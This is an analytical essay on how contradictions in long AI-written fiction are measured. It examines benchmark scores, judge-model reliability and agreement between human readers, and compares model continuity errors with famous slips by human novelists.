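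Even with the marker, not every length is comparable. At 10,000 words, the judged stretch includes the opening chapters, which have little before them to contradict, while at every greater length at least 10,000 words precede the stretch. That difference alone could explain why the reported density rises between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Abandoned plot elements also complicate the comparison, because the judge looks for them in the whole story but their count is divided by the length of the final stretch only. For NSTAgent with GPT-5.6 Luna, their share of all reports grew from 15% at 10,000 words to 26% at 100,000.

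For stories of 20,000 words or more, the fixed stretch does give a better test of how errors grow. Suppose that every 10,000 words add F facts. In a 20,000-word story, the facts in the final stretch then form about F² pairs with earlier facts and F²/2 pairs with each other. In a 100,000-word story, they form about 9F² and F²/2, which is more than six times as many pairs in total. If every pair were equally likely to contain a contradiction, the density should have risen about sixfold. DeepSeek's rose by only 8% with a rolling summary, and it fell with NSTAgent. So the risk doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pairs, at least for the kinds of contradiction this judge can detect.

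### From 0.113 to 5.4

GPT-5 scored 0.113 on ConStory-Bench. In Wan and Chen's study, the newer GPT-5.6 Luna wrote stories of about the same length in a single call and scored 5.4, about 48 times as high. Both scores count each subtype of contradiction at most once per story. The two tests used different judges, judge instructions, story requests and writing models. We can use other results to estimate how much each difference might contribute to the gap.

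The requests explain almost nothing. Wan and Chen used only those that supply a bare premise, and GPT-5's score on these was 0.11.

The choice of judge model explains a little of the difference in scores. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* used the same judge as Wan and Chen but kept the original checker. GPT-5 scored 0.200 when it had the full text of its story so far, 1.8 times its score with o4-mini as the judge. Even that may overstate the judge's effect, because GPT-5 wrote these stories in instalments. How a model writes can affect its score more than the choice of judge does, since the same judge gave GPT-5 a score of 1.350 when it had no retrieved memory.

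The best evidence for the effect of the instructions comes from a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Writing without any special system, it scored 1.07 in the ConWriter study, where a separate team, Li and colleagues, followed the official protocol. In Wan and Chen's study it scored 6.2, about 5.8 times as much. If the judge model accounts for a factor of 1.8, the instructions account for the remaining factor of 3.2.

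| What changed | Factor it could explain |
|---|---|
| Requests | About 1 |
| Judge model | Up to 1.8 |
| Instructions | About 3.2 |
| Writing model | About 8, as the remainder |

The factors multiply to roughly 48 only because the last one is defined as whatever the others leave unexplained. That last factor would mean that GPT-5.6 Luna makes eight times as many errors as GPT-5. The estimate for the instructions is also weak. The ConWriter figure comes from 20 stories, which are less than half as long as those in the other study.

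The factors may not multiply. The new instructions might lead the judge to report about five subtypes in any 10,000-word story, good or bad. If so, GPT-5 would also have scored about five under them, and the writing model would account for none of the difference. The false alarms on harmless statements and the similar scores of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna make this a serious possibility. The writing model's share could therefore be anything from a factor of 1 to a factor of 8. Researchers could settle this by having both judges read the same stories by GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with both sets of instructions.

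Until someone does that, a CED means little by itself. Comparisons within one study are much safer, because a judge that flags too many contradictions does so for every system. Even then, a judge might favour stories by a model from its own family. Wan and Chen acknowledge this risk, since one DeepSeek model judged another's stories.

### What human readers agree on

Human readers are the obvious check on a model judge, but they also have to agree with each other. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* includes a small study of this agreement, using 36 stories that GPT-5 wrote for 12 of the ConStory-Bench requests with three different memory systems. Two people with a background in narrative analysis read each story independently and decided whether it contained each of the 19 subtypes of error, making 684 decisions each.

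| | Second reader: error | Second reader: no error |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: error | 7 | 5 |
| First reader: no error | 6 | 666 |

The readers gave the same answer 673 times, so their raw agreement was 98.4%. This sounds better than it is. Someone who never opened the stories and answered "no error" every time would have agreed with the first reader 98.2% of the time. Kappa, the statistic used earlier for PRELUDE's labels, allows for this. The first reader reported 12 errors and the second 13, so the agreement to expect by chance is

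(12/684 × 13/684) + (672/684 × 671/684) ≈ 0.964

and

κ = (0.984 − 0.964) / (1 − 0.964) ≈ 0.55

That is moderate agreement. Of the 18 errors that at least one reader reported, both reported only seven.

A coordinator then settled the disagreements and counted five errors. Both readers had agreed on seven, so the coordinator must have rejected at least two that they had each found independently, and the paper doesn't explain why. The true number of errors in these stories could reasonably be five, seven or 18, depending on whose judgment is used.

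The model judge did fairly well. It found four of the five errors the coordinator counted, but it also reported four that were wrong. It ranked the three systems in nearly the same order as the human readers did. For the stories written with the full text available, the readers' CED of 0.096 comes from a single error in 12 stories. By the usual statistics for rare events, the underlying rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.5, which is still far below 5.4.

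People may overlook errors, as they overlook Moses on the ark. If these readers were as inattentive as the hurried novelists, who found 14% of the errors, correcting for missed errors would raise the rate from 0.096 to about 0.7. Wan and Chen's judge would still report many more errors in GPT-5.6 Luna's stories than careful people seem to find in GPT-5's. Some of those extra reports may be real contradictions that no reader would notice, and it is debatable whether a novelist should care about them.

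### What a perfect score leaves out

Suppose a model writes 9,000 words in which Ines sits by a window and watches the rain. Nothing else happens, so there is nothing to contradict, and the story gets a CED of zero and the highest possible Q for its length. A story of unrelated but compatible details, like the example of the man who takes a train to Istanbul and likes spinach, would score nearly as well.

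The 19 subtypes do cover a few failures of coherence, such as effects without causes and abandoned plot elements, but a story has to attempt something before it can fail in either way. Any measure of errors per word favors cautious writing, since a story that never mentions a date can't get one wrong. The survival rate similarly favored the narrator of *Iron Man* that hardly moved the plot.

CED also gives every error the same weight, so the key in chapter 20, which undermines the novel's central plot, counts no more than a change in the colour of the tin box, which undermines nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judge treats consistency as yes or no and can't recognise when an author has planted a contradiction to set up a later surprise. The judge might therefore count Tomas's secret visit to the river with a magnet as an error.

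Researchers often add a separate score for quality, but these scores can miss differences between methods and contradictions between chapters. Wan and Chen had their judge rate each story from 1 to 10 on five criteria. At 10,000 words, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 9.23 when it wrote in a single call, 9.23 with a rolling summary and 9.26 with NSTAgent. Scores this high leave little room to show a difference. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, the judge scored novels of at least 40,000 words one chapter at a time, then scored the whole from a summary, with coherence as one of the criteria. But a judge that reads chapter 20 alone has no information about the river, and a summary may well have dropped it. Over 15 complete stories, the judge's overall scores had a correlation of 0.55 with those of human readers. They differed from a reader's scores by about as much as two readers' scores differed from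 each other.

A better measure could start by counting contradictions more accurately. The judge would check fixed stretches from the beginning, middle and end of each story, since endings may have their own kinds of error. A second pass would look for anything that explains an apparent conflict, such as a drought or a flashback, and merge reports that share one cause. Wan and Chen have already written some of the necessary instructions. When training a small model to write more consistently, they told the judge that scored its chapters not to penalise lies, disputed testimony, dreams, figurative language or established supernatural rules. In every study, researchers could also plant some contradictions and some harmless statements, and publish how many of each the judge reported.

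The denominator needs to change as well. Instead of dividing by words, researchers could count the occasions on which a story relies on something it established earlier:

error rate = references back that conflict with the story / all references back

The story about the rain would then have a denominator close to zero, because it brings back almost no earlier details, and a report would show that. A writer who brings back fifty earlier details and gets one wrong would score better than a writer who gets one of two wrong.

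Coherence would need separate tests. A judge could map the causal links between the main events and count how many events lead to later ones. It could also list the questions the story raises and check whether the ending resolves each one or leaves it open on purpose. Deleting chapters is a cruder test, but harder to game. If readers who never saw chapter 7 can follow the rest of the novel as easily as those who did, then either the chapter was padding or the later chapters fail to account for what happened in it. The version in which Ines simply opens her box would fail this test because it makes perfect sense without chapter 7.

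## Do models fail the way human writers do?

To say that language models fail like human writers is to make three separate claims: that they make the same kinds of errors, that the same conditions cause those errors, and that the same remedies work. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a tired typist and a scanning program can both turn "modern" into "modem", but the typist does it because of fatigue and the program because of smudged paper, so rest would help only the typist.

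### Slips in published novels

One of the best-documented human slips closely resembles the one with Ines's key. In the first edition of *Don Quixote*, which came out at the end of 1604, Sancho Panza's donkey disappears and later reappears, both times without explanation. Cervantes tried to repair this in the second edition a few months later. He added two passages, nearly eighty lines in all, about the theft and return of the donkey, as the Cervantes scholar Francisco Rico describes in *Historia del texto*. But he put the first in chapter 23, where it fixed nothing, and Sancho is riding the donkey again later in that chapter. Rico infers that Cervantes looked at parts of the printed book but never reread it line by line. The 1608 edition removed some of the inconsistencies, while other Spanish printers kept them.

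Cervantes joked about the problem in the second part of *Don Quixote* (1615). A character objects that Sancho was riding the donkey before he got it back, and Sancho replies that "either the historian was wrong or the printer made a mistake." Rico conjectures that some of the novel's most obvious breaks in continuity arose during revision and printing. Authors usually revised a scribe's clean copy, adding changes in the margins or on extra sheets and marking where each belonged. While officials were examining that copy, Cervantes probably revised another one and then transferred his changes carelessly. At least three typesetters then worked on different pages at once and finished the main text in about two months.

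Other famous slips seem to have different causes.

| Book | Slip | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| *Don Quixote* | Sancho's donkey vanishes and returns | Late changes that Cervantes didn't carry through |
| *The Newcomes* | A lord's mother dies, then turns out to be alive | Monthly instalments |
| The Sherlock Holmes stories | Watson's war wound moves from his shoulder to his leg | A lapse of memory between books |
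| *Robinson Crusoe* | Crusoe undresses to swim to a wreck, then fills his pockets with biscuit | Possibly no slip at all |

On the last pages of *The Newcomes*, Thackeray admits that he killed off a character's mother and later brought her back to life. Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in the first Holmes novel and in his leg in the second. The obvious guess is that Conan Doyle forgot, since the novels appeared three years apart, but that is only a guess. Ahuja and colleagues class this error as harmless. They cite David Lewis, who proposed that readers make sense of an inconsistent story through corrected versions that stay close to the original. Watson has a war wound whether the correction puts it in his shoulder or his leg, so readers lose very little. Readers have mocked *Robinson Crusoe* since it appeared in 1719 because Crusoe undresses to swim to the wreck and then fills his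 pockets there, but he soon mentions that he swam out in his breeches, so human readers also report errors that aren't there.

Language models make similar errors. GPT-5.6 Luna changed a bishop's name partway through a story, and other models have changed a character's eye colour or brought back an object with no explanation. The first claim is true at this level of description, but it is easy to satisfy because a list of 19 subtypes covers almost any contradiction. A stricter version would require people and models to make each kind of error about equally often. Famous slips can't test this, because they include only the errors that editors missed in books with enough readers for someone to notice.

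Some models also make errors that are hard to imagine a person making. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) had small models rewrite the endings of very short stories after a change near the beginning. In one story, Kimmy is on her way to Paris when her plane crashes and kills everyone on board. In one version, the crash then kills her a second time. In another, from a model trained on human examples of the task, the dead passengers go shopping and see the sights. A person might lose track of a donkey over several chapters, but would hardly forget a fatal crash in the previous sentence. However, both versions came from Llama 3.1 8B, which is far weaker than current frontier models.

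### What makes writers lose track

The psychologist Ronald Kellogg argued that planning, putting ideas into words and revising all compete for limited working memory. To measure the effort, he had people respond as fast as they could to occasional tones while they wrote. A slower response meant that writing was taking more of their attention. In experiments published in 1988, students who made an outline first wrote better letters. Telling them to write a rough first draft instead of a polished one didn't improve the letters. An outline presumably helps because the writer does some of the planning before having to find the words.

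Memory load can also make people break rules they know well. In 1994, Michel Fayol and two colleagues dictated French sentences such as "Le chien des voisins arrive" ("The neighbours' dog is arriving"). The verb should be singular to agree with "chien", but the plural "arrivent" sounds the same. Adults wrote the plural more often when they also had to remember unrelated words, because they had too little attention left to apply the rule. These experiments concern letters and verb endings, so they only suggest what happens to a novelist keeping track of six characters and a subplot.

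Writers also overlook errors in their own work. Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton found in 1993 that students caught fewer mistakes in their own essays than in other people's. One explanation is that writers know what the text should say and so pay less attention to what it does say. A novelist who knows that Tomas recovered the key with a magnet could easily fail to notice that the scene is not in the book.

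Models don't get tired or forget between sessions. A novelist who took a month off after chapter 7 would probably remember less of it, while a model given the same text a month later would be in the same position as before. The information a model has depends on what the program around it supplies. With only a rolling summary, DeepSeek lost the fact that a prophecy-stone had already sung, much as Conan Doyle may have forgotten where he had put Watson's wound. But forgetting can't explain why the narrators in the interactive film stories contradicted facts listed in their own prompts.

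People also make mistakes when they have the text in front of them. Cervantes had the printed book when he put the theft of the donkey in the wrong place, but he probably skipped the pages that would have shown him the problem. A model processes its whole prompt, so the second claim is much more plausible for a model that writes from a summary than for one that has the full text.

### Story bibles, copy editors and continuity supervisors

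Novelists and television writers often keep a story bible, a record of characters' ages, histories and relationships and the rules of their world. It is especially useful when several people write the same series. A copy editor lists each name, date and physical description in the finished manuscript and checks later mentions against the list. Film crews have a harder problem because they shoot scenes out of order. A continuity supervisor writes down what each actor is wearing and holding, so that a glass is still half full in a shot filmed three weeks later.

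*Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026) describes a program that does part of this last job. It finds pairs of scenes that may need to match and collects the script's details about the people, places and objects in each. A language model then decides whether the two scenes belong to the same production setup, and the program links the matching scenes into chains. The chains show a crew which scenes have to agree, but they don't identify inconsistencies between them.

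NSTAgent's record of characters, events and obligations is in effect a story bible, and it reduced contradictions in models' long stories. Written records therefore help both human writers and models, which supports the third claim. This is only weak evidence about the second claim, because a record helps a writer who has forgotten earlier details and also one who never had them, such as a model starting chapter 20 without the earlier chapters.

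A copy editor also helps because they don't know what the author meant to write. Whether a second model helps in the same way is less clear. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) tested models' feedback on short stories in which the researchers had planted problems. The suggestions often failed to address those problems, and models called some stories "perfect" that human readers thought still needed work. A second copy of the same model may also miss the same errors as the first. Researchers could easily adapt Daneman and Stainton's experiment by asking a model to look for contradictions in its own stories and in another model's, without telling it which are which.

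### Old tales and modern retellings

Ahuja and colleagues came closest to counting errors in human and model fiction side by side. They asked several models to retell 207 old stories in a modern setting and to summarise 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each. They checked the originals and the new versions for continuity errors using their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second run of the model checking its answers. The last column below, calculated from the published scores, shows how often that detector wrongly flagged comparable intact stories in their earlier tests.

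| Texts | Flagged | False alarms on comparable intact stories |
|---|---|---|
| Originals of the retellings | 14% | 15% |
| Retellings by the best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27% | 15% |
| Retellings by the worst model, GPT-4o-mini | 53% | 15% |
| Originals of the summaries | 31% | 30% |
| Summaries by the best model, GPT-4o | 45% | 15% |

The detector flagged the originals about as often as it would have if none of them contained an error. Some may still contain errors, because some of the apparent false alarms in those tests were real errors. But false alarms probably account for most of the 14% and 31%.

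The noise can be removed, at least roughly. If f is the share of texts flagged, a the false-alarm rate and d the share of real errors that the detector finds, then

share of texts with an error = (f − a) / (d − a)

On the shorter stories, d was 63%, so the formula gives 25% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's retellings, 79% for GPT-4o-mini's and 63% for GPT-4o's summaries. The raw figures for the summaries understate the gap because the originals are much longer and the detector raises more false alarms on long texts.

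These estimates assume that the detector is as accurate on the models' versions as on old tales, which is doubtful. A talking horse is normal in a fairy tale. When a retelling put one in a modern setting and no character reacted, Ahuja and colleagues counted it as an inconsistency, although plenty of modern novels do this deliberately. The detector also misread a summary of "The Red Shoes" that was confusing but didn't contradict itself. In the summary, Karen receives "the very red shoes she had admired", and the detector treated these as an earlier pair that had been burned, but in the original she had admired a princess's shoes.

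Other errors are real, and they follow a pattern in which the model drops a small event but keeps a later one that depends on it. In one summary, a merchant sells the same cat three times, because the model left out that the cat kept returning to the ship. In another, a dragon that is asleep for a year chases a prince, because the model omitted the brothers who woke it. In a retelling of a ghost story, three men sit down together in a haunted house, and an hour later one of them walks in through the back door. According to Ahuja and colleagues, the original mentions him leaving. Human authors make a similar mistake when they change part of a story late and don't update the rest, but the model had the complete original in its prompt.

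A person abridging the same tale could easily leave out the dragon's brothers too, and the experiment compares the models' versions only with finished originals, not with human retellings. Generations of listeners have had the chance to question gaps in the plots of traditional tales, and collectors then edited the tales for print, so anyone's first attempt would probably look worse beside them. The models were also old, all available by early 2025. The experiment shows that those models often damaged a sound plot when they rewrote it, but not that they did so more often than people would.

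### Forgetting a fact and failing to use it

Models could fail as human writers do without having human memories. No novelist compares each new sentence with every earlier one, and the box experiments suggest that models, too, gather facts mainly when something prompts them to. Either could overlook the river when writing chapter 20, because nothing about Ines sitting down with her box points to it. If they share this weakness, both should make most of their errors about facts the story mentions only once, and both should benefit from a list of unresolved plot threads. The second prediction fits Wan and Chen's finding that the model abandoned more plot threads when they removed NSTAgent's record.

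Models may differ from human writers in how they use a fact once they have recalled it. A novelist reminded that the key is in the river will normally see the problem at once. Models can have the relevant information and still not act on it, as with the cheeseburger stories. De Langis and colleagues conclude from these stories that models lack a robust process for monitoring coherence as they read. People have such lapses too, as the Moses illusion shows, so the difference may be one of degree.

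| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Common mistake when looking for errors | Overlooking a detail | Objecting to a bluff or a fairy-tale convention |
| Access to earlier chapters while writing | Memory, notes, and pages they may not reread | Full text, a summary or a record, depending on the program |
| Effect of a month's break | Details fade, but their own errors may be easier to see | None |
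| Effect of written records | Helpful | Helpful |

The first row needs some caution because it comes from tests in which people and models looked for errors in other writers' stories, and someone who overlooks details as a reader won't necessarily make the matching mistakes as a writer. The row also doesn't describe every model, since o1 raised fewer false alarms than the students did.

### The missing comparison

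A fair test would have people and models write first drafts under the same conditions, and have the same readers mark them all. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have parts of this design. Li and colleagues report ConStory-Bench results only for models, although its prompts are based on existing stories, some by amateur writers. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, people looked for contradictions, but only in stories by GPT-5. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) discusses comparisons of stories that people and models wrote for the same tasks, such as describing a sequence of film images. It concludes that the human stories were less predictable and more cohesive, but a cohesive story can still contradict itself.

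Liu and colleagues used nearly the right design, but at a much smaller scale. They took 50 of the short stories with a changed event, each with one new ending by a person and three by small models. Three readers rated all 200 versions without knowing which were which, and the human versions came first on every measure, including freedom from contradiction. But the stories are only about five sentences long, and the researchers chose the 50 on which the models' answers differed most, so they may not be typical.

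The readers also disagreed about what counts as a contradiction. One judged 27% of the versions illogical and another only 4.5%. In one story, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money and looks around the shop for something else he can afford. One reader called this impossible, since he could afford nothing. Another assumed that he had left the bicycle money at home but still had some change. Because readers can disagree about a case like this, a study of whole novels will need more than a simple count of contradictions.

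The annotation method in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) could help with this. People marked the exact words that contained a problem, assigned one of ten error types, rated its severity and explained their reasoning. The researchers chose types that ordinary people could learn to use in an hour or two. The explanations could help a later reader separate a real contradiction from a difference of interpretation, and the severity ratings could let Watson's wound count less than the key.

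People and models also attempt different kinds of story. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with versions that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote from the same premises. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. According to the model that classified them, 79% of the models' stories had no subplot, compared with 57% of the human ones. The human writers also used more flashbacks and jumps in time. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), which compares characters in human and model stories, likewise finds that models tend to avoid risks and tie up loose ends. Neither study counted contradictions, but a story with a subplot and a flashback gives its writer more chances to introduce them. If people and models made errors at the same rate per word, the people would therefore arguably have done better.

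The main obstacle to comparing models with human writers is probably the amount of writing and checking required. The readers in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* confirmed five errors in 36 stories of about 9,000 words each. If people's first drafts contained twice as many, a study would need about 170 stories each from models and people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about three million words, and each story would need at least two careful readers. Longer stories with more subplots would probably yield more errors per story, but they would take longer to write and check.

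Such a study should also vary how much of their earlier text the writers can see. Half of the people and half of the models would have all their earlier chapters while they wrote, and the rest would have only a page of notes. If access to the chapters eliminated most of the people's errors but few of the models', forgetting would explain most of the human errors, and most of the models' errors would need another explanation.
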